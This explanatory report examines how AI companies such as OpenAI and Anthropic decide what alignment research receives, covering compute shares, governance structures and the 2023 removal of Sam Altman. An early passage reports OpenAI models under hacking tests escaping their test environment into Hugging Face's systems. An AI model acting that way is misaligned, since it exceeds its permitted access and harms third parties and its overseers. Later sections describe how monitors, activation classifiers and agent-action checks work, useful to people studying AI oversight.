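# How boards and executives at AI companies decide what alignment research receives

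## What does alignment research need, and who grants it?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what their developers intend and remain responsive to human oversight. A good part of it takes place inside the companies that build the most capable systems, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic and Google DeepMind, because they have the systems and the hardware. The researchers are employees, so directors and managers decide how many of them there are, how much computing power they may use, which models they may study and whether anyone has to act on what they find. Much of the evidence on how these decisions are made concerns OpenAI, where leaders have described parts of the process publicly and staff have described other parts to reporters.

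### Alignment research and the rest of safety work

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes alignment in *An Alien Mind* (2026) as getting an AI to "try to do the right thing" by human standards. He divides it into goal alignment, which concerns whether a system tries to accomplish the goal someone has set for it, and value alignment, which concerns whether it holds to general principles when instructions conflict or the situation is unlike anything in its training.

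The difficulty in both cases is generalisation. Developers can reward good behaviour only in training situations, but the model is then used in others. Pachocki's example is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills got out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts code and AI models. The models kept to one limit by not trying to trick people into giving them access, but they crossed other limits that they had been taught in other settings. Alignment researchers need to work out why one limit carried over and the others did not, and change the training accordingly.

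Safety work is broader than alignment research and includes several jobs that need different people and tools. Misuse prevention deals with customers who want harmful help. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI proposed using automated systems to spot patterns of serious abuse in customers' traffic, so that its staff would not see the content. Risk evaluation measures what a model is capable of. That month, OpenAI tested the hacking ability of Astra, then an unreleased model. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's "critical" tier, at which a model can find and exploit serious flaws in hardened systems on its own.

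Monitoring means watching models while they run. At OpenAI, an automated system reads a model's step-by-step reasoning and alerts staff to anything suspicious. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Security covers the computers and networks used for this work. After the Hugging Face incident, this meant attacking OpenAI's own research systems to find and fix weak points.

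These distinctions matter when reading a budget, because a total for "safety" means little unless one knows what the company included. OpenAI puts its monitoring overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors (inference is running a trained model, as opposed to training it). That is a large safety expense, and it could double without alignment researchers receiving any more compute. Monitoring and research do overlap, though. Pachocki argues that, since nobody has a satisfactory theory of how models generalise, the ability to check alignment techniques is arguably more important than the techniques themselves. Monitoring supplies much of that ability, so OpenAI could fairly count part of its monitoring costs as research.

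### What a team needs

Staff is the easiest resource for outsiders to count. Compute, the processing power used to train, run and study models, is harder for them to see. It comes mostly from specialised chips (GPUs). Alignment researchers often train a model in several ways and compare how the versions behave, so like the company's other teams, they need chips to train and run models.

Alignment researchers also need access to unreleased models, because a finding about last year's model may not hold for the next one. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely less and less on reading its models' reasoning, partly because newer models have become much smarter even without writing out their reasoning. A researcher with access only to older models would have had trouble noticing this. Outsiders are at a further disadvantage because OpenAI deliberately hid the raw reasoning of o1-preview, its first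 reasoning model, from customers.

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that companies like OpenAI are in a unique position to do work that depends on frontier models and significant compute. The claim is self-serving but probably right for experimental work, though it does not hold for all alignment research. In the same announcement, OpenAI gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK AI Security Institute. The fund's grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million and support work in areas that include complexity theory and game theory. Such research can often be done without a GPU cluster.

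Time before a release is also a resource, since staff can seldom fix a problem they find the day before launch. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman recalls that OpenAI waited six months between completing GPT-4 and launching it in March 2023. In a July 2026 memo, the company's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that release cycles "have come down greatly".

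Finally, alignment research needs authority, which means that someone with power over the decision has to listen to the researchers. Fortune (2024) reported that many OpenAI staff thought the o1 model was not ready to be unveiled, and that chief executive Sam Altman pushed to launch it anyway. The objectors were not necessarily safety researchers, but the case shows that people can have access to a model and an opinion about it and still have little influence over its release.

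An alignment team can keep its staff and still lack the compute it needs. In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the compute the company had secured by then. Half a dozen unnamed sources told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the company routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips. The team still had about 25 people when OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024. It had published a paper on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, also said after he resigned that "sometimes we were struggling for compute".

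The sources also linked the shortage of chips to the team's lack of authority. They thought Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and the team's other leader, had been the only member with enough political capital to argue successfully for its compute, and he stopped working there after the board crisis of November 2023. One source disagreed about the timing, saying the trouble had existed from the start.

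### From the board to the chips

At OpenAI, the chain of decision begins with a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI Group, the company that builds and sells the models. Under the arrangement that OpenAI's *Our structure* describes, in force since October 2025, the Foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time.

The Foundation, a charity, can choose the company's board without owning most of the business because it alone holds special voting rights. This makes it the controlling shareholder. When the arrangement took effect, the Foundation held 26% of the shares and Microsoft roughly 27%, with employees, former employees and investors holding the rest.

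OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' interests. OpenAI (2025) wrote that such a company "has to consider the interests of both shareholders and the mission", but directors could probably give alignment research either 1% or 30% of compute and say in either case that they had considered the mission. Anthropic has the same legal form, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* notes, and also has a body of trustees who elect some of its directors.

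For some decisions, OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring, reads the final terms as requiring directors to put the mission ahead of shareholders' interests when they decide on safety and security, and as giving the Foundation the power to halt a model's release. Those terms can provide more time before a release and strengthen requests for it, but they do not assign anyone staff or chips. OpenAI says a committee of the Foundation's board governs safety and security practices, and mentions no role for the board in dividing compute. The Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, to that committee, so at least one member knows firsthand what such a team asks for.

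The board can also choose the chief executive. OpenAI's board used this power in November 2023 when it dismissed Altman, although he soon returned.

The chief executive and his closest colleagues then set priorities. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI is "so compute bottlenecked" that it has to prune, and gave the cancellation of Sora, its video generator, as an example. Pachocki writes that the company could make its models better at mathematics research but does not prioritise it, because he regards automated AI research and automated alignment research as more urgent. Both men are describing their own decisions, so their accounts are better evidence of how the process runs than of how well alignment fares in it.

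Research leaders divide the compute, as Chen explained in Core Memory's podcast interview *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025). Every one to two months, he and Pachocki go through a spreadsheet of about 300 projects, try to understand each one, and rank them. They then allocate compute, which Chen regards as one way to show a research staff of about 500 what the priorities are. He said the hardest decisions concern a project "that we just can't fund right now". The spreadsheet is not public, so outsiders cannot see where alignment projects rank.

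There is less evidence about decisions below that level. Chen remarked that people are creative in attempting "backroom deals" for GPUs, which confirms that teams lobby but offers little detail on how requests succeed or fail. Kahn's unnamed sources gave a more detailed account of an earlier management. They said OpenAI reassessed compute budgets every quarter, and researchers with a new project could ask for "flex" capacity in between. They also said that Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, told the Superalignment team its requests had failed, and that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. Neither answered Fortune's request for comment. Several sources agreed on the pattern, but no published document shows an individual request and why it was refused.

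A team lead usually reports through other managers to the people who allocate resources, and the managers along this reporting line set the team's budget and priorities. OpenAI changed the reporting line for its safety teams in July 2026. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), which relays Wired's account of Chen's memo, the teams now report to Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety. Chen publicly justified the change by saying that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches.

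Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* gives the case for and against putting safety staff inside the research organisation. Safety staff who arrive at the end of development find that others have already made many of the decisions that shaped the model. But a separate team can push back against people whose job is to make models more capable, and it is less clear who would do so once both groups are under one manager. The better arrangement depends largely on which resource the safety team lacks. Working inside the research organisation probably brings it closer to new models and chips, while a separate manager may find it easier to ask for a delay.

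### Competing with training runs and customers

Alignment experiments use chips that could otherwise train the next model or serve paying customers. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* describes a video in which OpenAI's Greg Brockman says that demand for products such as image generation makes it hard to launch new features and invest in research. Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win* reports that in June 2026 he predicted worldwide demand for compute would exceed supply.

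Muppidi reports in *OpenAI Executive Explains the Insatiable Appetite For AI Chips* that Peter Hoeschele, who runs OpenAI's Stargate data centre team, described the company's models as essentially in constant training, whereas OpenAI used to stop training a model at a certain point. If so, other teams presumably have fewer chances to borrow idle machines. Alignment researchers also compete with other researchers for compute. Chen says that exploratory research, the search for the next big method, takes more compute than training the models OpenAI releases.

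There is a serious argument that putting customers first increases the total resources available, but it doesn't show how to divide them. OpenAI's August 2026 newsletter describes a cycle in which wide use brings in revenue, revenue pays for compute and research, and the research produces better models that more people use. Without paying customers there would be far fewer chips, and alignment researchers benefit from a larger total like everyone else. But a manager can use this argument to postpone the same alignment request every quarter.

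The division then depends on what results each team can show from its chips, which puts alignment teams at a disadvantage. A product team can point to revenue, and a team training a new model can point to test scores. An alignment team has to make a claim about how a model will behave in situations that nobody has tried. Pachocki says that rewarding a model for following a written specification "can be very effective in the average case" and can also be brittle. A team could therefore present excellent average results at one planning meeting and have to explain an incident at the next. When the work does prevent an accident, it is hard to prove that the accident would have happened otherwise. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety group, made a related point about OpenAI's slowdown in training in August 2026, saying that the effort's robustness would depend on market pressure and on how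 hard alignment is to verify.

Long-term alignment research also fits poorly with short budget cycles. The Superalignment team was preparing for systems that did not exist, on a compute budget that came up for review every three months. When the team dissolved, Altman and Brockman laid out an approach that, according to Kahn, emphasized testing models under development much more than theoretical work on future ones. Such testing is easier to justify at a planning meeting because it produces results within a release cycle.

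Some alignment research does produce revenue quickly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and training then favours the kind they prefer. Pachocki calls the method key to training the early AI assistants, which ties it directly to revenue. Goal alignment in general has this advantage, because customers will pay for a system that does what they ask. Value alignment, which Pachocki says he generally means when he talks about the field's long-term importance, is harder to sell because its benefits show mainly in unfamiliar situations. A customer who never encounters one has little reason to pay for it.

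## How much do companies give to alignment and safety work?

The public figures from 2026 on what AI companies give to alignment and safety work are mostly head counts and shares of compute. Nearly all of them cover safety work as a whole, so the part that goes to alignment research is unknown. The percentages are also of different totals, so figures such as 3%, 6% and 20% can't be compared to find which company gives the most.

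### Counting staff from outside

In March 2026 Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, identified 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. They made up about 3.4% of the four companies' estimated total of more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic had 119 of the 373, or nearly a third. The figures appeared in a Bloomberg Opinion column carried by Mint. The columnist turned to Glass.ai after the companies declined to provide their own numbers.

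Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people doing safety-related work. It included people who align models with human values, keep AI tools secure or try to stop chatbots from sending users into psychosis. Alignment researchers are therefore only some of the 373 people, and the column does not estimate how many.

The count of 373 could be too low or too high. Glass.ai would have missed many employees who have no public profile, or whose profile doesn't mention safety. But it also considered people with the title "member of technical staff", which can cover almost any engineer or researcher, as well as safety fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, who are often outsiders paid for reporting flaws. Some of the 373 may therefore not belong among the 11,000. The 11,000 also includes salespeople, lawyers and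 all other staff, so the safety share of technical staff is probably higher than 3.4%.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the estimates were too low, but again declined to provide better ones. xAI did not respond. Anthropic made the most specific objection, saying that safety was part of the work of all its key teams and that 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose day job is reducing risks. This is plausible, since an engineer on a training team who spends most of the week testing for dangerous behaviour may well have no safety title. But the error would have to be very large to change the general picture, because even if the true share were only 10%, Glass.ai must have missed about two in every three safety workers.

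The column also mentions two cases that show why headcount is a limited measure. One person was the primary author of the "constitution", the 84-page set of moral guidelines that Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. At DeepMind, which has a staff of about 4,000, about twelve people did most of the work on protein folding that earned its chief executive a share of a Nobel Prize. The columnist uses these cases to argue that companies put few people on the work they are proudest of. The cases are equally good evidence that a few people can do important work if the company gives them what they need, including compute.

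### What OpenAI's percentages measure

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which put monitoring overhead at roughly 20%, also describes how the monitoring uses this compute. Activation classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. When they detect something suspicious, they pass it to automated investigators, which use more compute. The investigators check the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events for signs of problems such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI says the overhead varies substantially between workloads, as one would expect when the checks that use more compute run only after an alarm.

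The 20% is a share of the inference that OpenAI monitors in this way. The monitoring covers reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and evaluations in which models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, as well as all other inference in which Astra uses tools. A spokesperson said the figure reflects internal research, according to The Next Web, so ordinary ChatGPT conversations appear to be excluded. OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total compute it monitors, so outsiders cannot convert the 20% into a share of the company's resources.

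News reports have made it harder to tell what the overhead is a percentage of. Fortune (2026) described it as an additional 20% burden on "aspects of training", which a reader could easily take to mean a whole training run. In reinforcement learning, though, the model first generates many attempts at a task, which is inference. The training process then adjusts the model to favour the attempts that scored well. If generating the attempts took half of a run's compute, a 20% overhead on that half would add 10% to the run.

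OpenAI's post covers alignment separately from monitoring. The company says it now applies its core alignment techniques at more stages of training for its most capable models. It is improving its reward models, which score behaviour during training, to better detect unsafe behaviour. It is also training models to be more honest about their actions and limitations. OpenAI says it continues to "invest aggressively" in alignment research, but gives no amount.

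Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told MIT Technology Review in September 2026 about a shift of 5% to 10% of compute towards safety. Because this figure describes a change, calculating the total budget would require knowing how much safety work received before and what Chen counted as safety work. The same description could fit a company that went from 1% to 8% and one that went from 15% to 22%. If Chen was including monitoring, his figure may overlap with the 20% overhead, so adding the two could count some compute twice.

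A compute share would not capture everything OpenAI gave up for safety in the summer of 2026. The company says its new security requirements delayed frontier research, and a delay may cost it more than the monitoring does. OpenAI moved safety and alignment workloads to its new secure environments first, while many Astra workloads were still on hold. This gave alignment researchers priority for a time, whatever their share of the chips. OpenAI also had one-off expenses, such as the compute it used to investigate the Hugging Face hack, which experts told Fortune probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

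### A company with 100 units of compute

Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and uses 40 of them to serve customers. Of the 60 it keeps for research and development, 45 go to making models more capable in ways that need no monitoring, and 10 go to inference that the company monitors. Monitoring adds 20% to those 10 units, or 2 units. The last 3 units go to alignment research. The company could correctly publish any of the following percentages.

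| What the company publishes | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, as a share of the inference it monitors | 2 ÷ 10 | 20% |
| Monitoring, as a share of all compute | 2 ÷ 100 | 2% |
| Alignment research, as a share of all compute | 3 ÷ 100 | 3% |
| Alignment research, as a share of research and development compute | 3 ÷ 60 | 5% |
| Monitoring and alignment research together, as a share of research and development compute | 5 ÷ 60 | 8% |

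Now suppose the company extends its monitoring from 10 units of inference to 30. Monitoring then uses 6 units, and the company can announce that it has raised its safety compute from 5 units to 9. The alignment researchers still have 3 units, or fewer if their managers took some of the extra 4 from them.

The 10 monitored units are an assumption, and the real number at OpenAI could be much higher. In The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), Chen says that long-term, foundational research takes up most of the company's compute and investment. If much of this research involves capable models using tools, OpenAI may monitor much of what it runs. If it monitored 50 units out of 100, monitoring would take 10 units, a considerable amount for any company. Chen was responding to a claim that original research had become difficult at OpenAI for anyone outside the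 central teams, and he did not say how much of the foundational research was alignment research.

Even at 10 units, monitoring would not replace research. Staff can use it to stop a run that has gone wrong, but not to learn how to train the next model differently. The company also has to pay for monitoring on every new run, while it can use a research result for years if the result carries over to later models.

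### Anthropic's 6% and 12%

Anthropic's figures come closer to a research budget. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week went to safety work, and that the share was 12% for research carried out by AI. The week ran from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and Anthropic disclosed the figures in September.

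Other news reports described these figures differently. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that 6% to 12% of the company's computing resources went toward "safety monitoring", and Scripps News used the same phrase. This is probably a mistake, because Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the oversight of AI agents and the allocation of compute as separate measurements, and the 6% and 12% come from the compute measurement.

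Anthropic published figures on how it monitors its agents. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on its most-used internal platform. One monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. Another reviews activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a human. These figures show roughly how much checking Anthropic does, but not how much compute the checking uses, so they can't be compared with OpenAI's 20%.

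Reading "6% to 12%" as a range is also misleading, because the 6% is safety's share of all research compute, while the 12% is its share of the compute for research done by AI. The overall total seems to include research done by AI. If it does, that research can account for at most half of the compute, since 12% of half is already 6% of the whole. If it accounts for a quarter, 4% of the compute for the remaining research goes to safety.

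Anthropic calls its figures conservative because it counted compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. But the figures cover only one week, which is a small sample. If a large training run happened to start or finish that week, the safety share would have changed even if the safety teams' compute had not. Anthropic also classified the compute itself. It plans to embed outside evaluators to monitor metrics of this kind, which would make later figures more reliable.

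Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports the company's caveat that a share of compute can understate safety research, because some of that research depends more on human expertise than on compute. This is a fair point, but the obvious remedy would be to also publish how many people work on safety, which Anthropic declined to do when it disputed Glass.ai's estimate.

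The 6% also leaves out the compute that serves customers. If research and development took half of Anthropic's compute, safety work would have received about 3% of the total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a project that may let outsiders make a better conversion. The project aims to estimate how much compute each of the largest developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, uses for research and development and for inference. It estimates what a company uses rather than owns, because some developers rent most of their chips. Such estimates could supply the total, but the companies would still have to disclose how much goes to safety.

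### Work that serves both purposes

Any figure a company discloses for its safety work depends on how it distinguishes safety from capability work. Much work, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, counts as both.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies regularly publish how they divide their compute among serving customers, classifiers that check for misuse, research that improves capabilities, research that does not, and idle chips. OpenAI could not then combine its monitoring and its alignment research in one "safety" total without anyone noticing. Dean and Larsen also propose that companies describe a random sample of the projects they say do not advance capabilities, so that readers could judge whether they are classified correctly.

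Dean and Larsen's definition is stricter than Anthropic's. They count any use of compute that improves capabilities at all as capabilities work, even if it also helps safety. A project that mainly makes a model more honest but also makes it slightly more useful would probably count as safety work under Anthropic's rule, as reported, but as capabilities work under theirs. Anthropic's 6% could therefore be lower under the stricter definition for the same work.

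Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer to err on the strict side. They want to slow AI progress by limiting the compute that companies spend on capabilities, which would give companies a reason to relabel their work. They therefore consider it much worse to misclassify capabilities work as something else than to make the opposite mistake. They treat activities that use little compute as negligible. This makes sense for limiting progress, but it makes their scheme a poor measure of alignment research, because it would count almost none of the work of theorists who hardly use any chips.

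Dean and Larsen think their basic method would fail against companies that tried to evade it, and that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. That may be precise enough for their purpose, since in their invented examples capabilities research takes 66% of compute at a company that is not slowing down and 20% at one that is. But if the error is six percentage points of all compute, the method could not reliably distinguish a company that gives 4% to alignment research from one that gives 8%.

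A share of compute is also only an input. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, point out that existing data may not reveal whether automated AI research speeds up capabilities more than safety. They propose tracking several measures together, including how researchers spend their time. A figure like Anthropic's 12% could rise even as safety work falls behind, if AI agents speed up capability researchers much more than safety researchers.

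### The proposal of one third

The best-known proposal for what share companies should give to safety came in October 2023, a few months after OpenAI promised 20% of its compute to its Superalignment team. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Bengio and Hinton had shared a Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on neural networks that helped make today's AI possible.

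"Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" (2023) argued that companies were putting enormous resources into making AI more powerful and far less into making it safe, although some safety problems were unsolved and would take years of research. Spending a third of the AI research and development budget on safety would bring the two efforts closer in scale. The version that *Science* published in 2024 estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications concerned safety.

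Publication counts are weak evidence about company budgets. They include papers from universities, and they miss work that a company keeps to itself or describes only in a blog post. They also count a proof worked out by hand the same as an experiment that needed thousands of chips. Still, the 1% to 3% is close to Glass.ai's 3.4% of staff, although the two figures measure very different things.

No figure from 2026 is directly comparable with one third of a research budget, which would cover salaries and ethical use as well as compute. The nearest is probably Anthropic's 6% of research compute, which would have to grow more than fivefold to reach a third. Anthropic's conservative counting can't explain a gap that wide unless a great deal of its research serves safety and capability equally.

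A fixed share grows with the company's research, and outsiders can check it from year to year if the definition stays the same. It also spares alignment researchers from justifying their compute at every planning meeting, which is probably the strongest reason for having one.

But nobody has shown that a third is the right amount, or that the right amount stays the same over time. A team can only use as much compute as its people have good ideas for experiments, and a manager who has to meet a quota may fill it with whatever can pass as safety. The share also doesn't determine where the compute comes from. If the research budget is fixed, a third for safety has to come out of capabilities research, but if the company enlarges that budget, the extra compute may come from what it would have used to serve customers.

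*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to compare these two sources. In the model, a company divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. A regulator tries to minimise the risk of catastrophe while limiting how much service customers lose and how long new capabilities are delayed. Taking compute from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capabilities research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but customers wait longer for better models. Which source is better depends on how much customers would gain once the period of rapid development is over. If they would gain a lot, delay does more harm and the compute should come from customers. Otherwise, some of it should come from capabilities research too.

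Among the constant-share rules that Gan tested, a company loses little by committing to a share before it knows how productive safety research will be, unless safety work also advances capability. Safety work sometimes does, as with reinforcement learning from human feedback. When customers supply the compute, the model's baseline favors relatively more safety research early on. This plan lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a lower-risk case.

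The starting probabilities of 75% and 25% are assumptions, and so is the rate at which safety research reduces danger. To set its own share with the model, a company would need to estimate how much safer each additional unit of compute makes its systems, and none of the figures published in 2026 measures that.

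## Why did the removal of OpenAI's chief executive fail in 2023?

A board can most strongly influence what executives give to alignment research by replacing the chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, though its complaints about him were not mainly about research budgets. The directors reinstated him within five days because nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, which also supplied OpenAI's compute. No court had reversed the dismissal, and shareholders had no vote on it.

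### A board without shareholders

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founders later discussed a for-profit structure but could not agree on one. According to testimony in Piedmont Exedra (2026), co-founder Elon Musk wanted control and a majority of the economic interest, and he left the board in early 2018.

By 2019 the remaining leaders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars for compute and staff, so they set up a company, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company because the nonprofit would receive any returns above a fixed limit. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return no more than $1 billion. OpenAI expected to set a lower limit for later investors.

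The nonprofit's board controlled this company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Every investor and employee had to accept in writing that the company's obligation to OpenAI's Charter, its statement of principles, came first, even if they lost their whole stake. In a later operating agreement, the company warned investors that it might never make a profit and advised them to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Not For Private Gain quotes a passage that put the duty to the mission ahead of any obligation to generate a profit.

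OpenAI's directors had no shareholders who could vote them out, as directors of an ordinary company do. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers hired as an expert witness, later testified in court that a nonprofit has no owners and that its board may dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing its mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

But the 2019 arrangement also made OpenAI dependent on employees and an investor who had no vote on its board. It offered staff equity like that of a start-up, so their wealth depended on the company's value. Microsoft became a partner in 2019, supplied much of the computing power and invested $10 billion in 2023. OpenAI could not have continued in anything like its existing form if it had lost either its staff or Microsoft.

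### 17 to 22 November 2023

In November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman (the chairman and company president) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist) worked at OpenAI. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Any four members could dismiss Altman.

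Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a partial record of his sworn testimony from October 2025, he explains that he waited until the board's majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened only after several directors left in quick succession. The independent directors then asked him for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. He sent it by disappearing email because he feared leaks, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

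The four directors announced Altman's dismissal on Friday 17 November. OpenAI (2023) said the reason was that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for the board to do its job. The statement contained no example. The directors also took Altman off the board, removed Brockman as chairman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They expected Brockman to stay at the company, but he resigned that day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed a report that three more people had left, including Jakub Pachocki, then director of research.

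Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the company's mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that it would be consistent with the mission. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he did not think OpenAI was in them.

That weekend the directors also discussed merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over. Sutskever said that he was very unhappy with the idea, that the other directors were much more supportive, and that the talks ended almost at once because Anthropic saw practical obstacles. The proposal had some basis in OpenAI's principles, because in 2019 OpenAI had said it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if investors got nothing, to avoid a race that would make safety hard to prioritise.

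Murati was trying to get Altman and Brockman back, and on Sunday 19 November the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a cofounder of the streaming site Twitch. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, Shear threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman. Late that night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team.

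On Monday, OpenAI employees wrote to the board that they might move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated the two men and resigned. They said Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed the letter, including Murati and Sutskever. Sutskever signed three days after the dismissal he had voted for, and testified that he did so to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026).

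Late on 21 November, California time, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him.

### Competing accounts of the cause

Much of the evidence about the directors' reasons comes from a lawsuit that Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, filed in 2024. He claimed that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by turning a charity into a business. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that on 18 May 2026 an advisory jury took about 90 minutes to find that he had sued too late, and the judge adopted its finding. Musk said he would appeal and complained that nobody had ruled on the merits, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against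 OpenAI*. The trial therefore produced sworn testimony about Altman's dismissal, but no ruling on why it happened or whether the directors were right.

The directors' main explanation is that they could not rely on what Altman told them. Toner testified that a pattern of behaviour concerning his honesty and resistance to oversight, rather than any single cause, led to the removal. One of her examples was that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). McCauley said the board had heard that other people at OpenAI were copying Altman's dishonesty. Murati complained that he would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Altman disputes this. When Musk's lawyer asked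 whether he was completely trustworthy, he replied "I believe so" (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*).

The law firm WilmerHale investigated the dismissal for a committee of OpenAI's new board, interviewing dozens of people and reviewing more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the old board had stated its reasons accurately and that trust between the board and Altman had broken down. It also found that the old board had acted within its discretion in dismissing Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

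WilmerHale also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, or about the pace of development. This is strong evidence against the theory that the directors had seen a dangerous new model and wanted to stop it. But safety was part of the dispute over Altman's candour. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. In a section of his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether Jason Kwon, another executive, thought GPT-4 Turbo had to go through the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed models before release. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* also lists the deployment of GPT-4 in India among the board's red flags. Outside directors largely have to take the chief executive's word that a review has happened,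 so if they stop believing him, they can no longer oversee safety, even if they have no objection to any particular product.

There was personal conflict too. In October 2023 Toner co-published a paper that compared Anthropic's approach to safety favourably with OpenAI's. She later said on a podcast that Altman had then lied to other directors to get her off the board (Fortune, 2024). By her account, the directors were already seriously discussing his dismissal, so the quarrel over the paper probably did not start those discussions. Sutskever thought publishing the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" and at one point supported her removal, though he soon voted with her to dismiss Altman. He also had his own grievances, including that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run.

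The weight each account deserves depends on what the witness could have seen. Toner and McCauley knew what Altman had told the board and how the directors reasoned, but they relied on employees for much of their information about events inside the company. Murati knew how Altman had dealt with her. Sutskever had some direct experience, and Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) describes a long effort to collect evidence, but much of his memo was second-hand. He said that most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. One passage, about Altman's exit from the start-up incubator Y Combinator, relied on Murati's account of what Brad Lightcap, another executive, had told her.

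Sutskever did not check this with Lightcap, and he did not ask Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo. Almost two years later, he still did not know whether the model had gone through the safety review. He said it had not occurred to him to speak to the people named in his memo because he fully believed Murati. He told the lawyers that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

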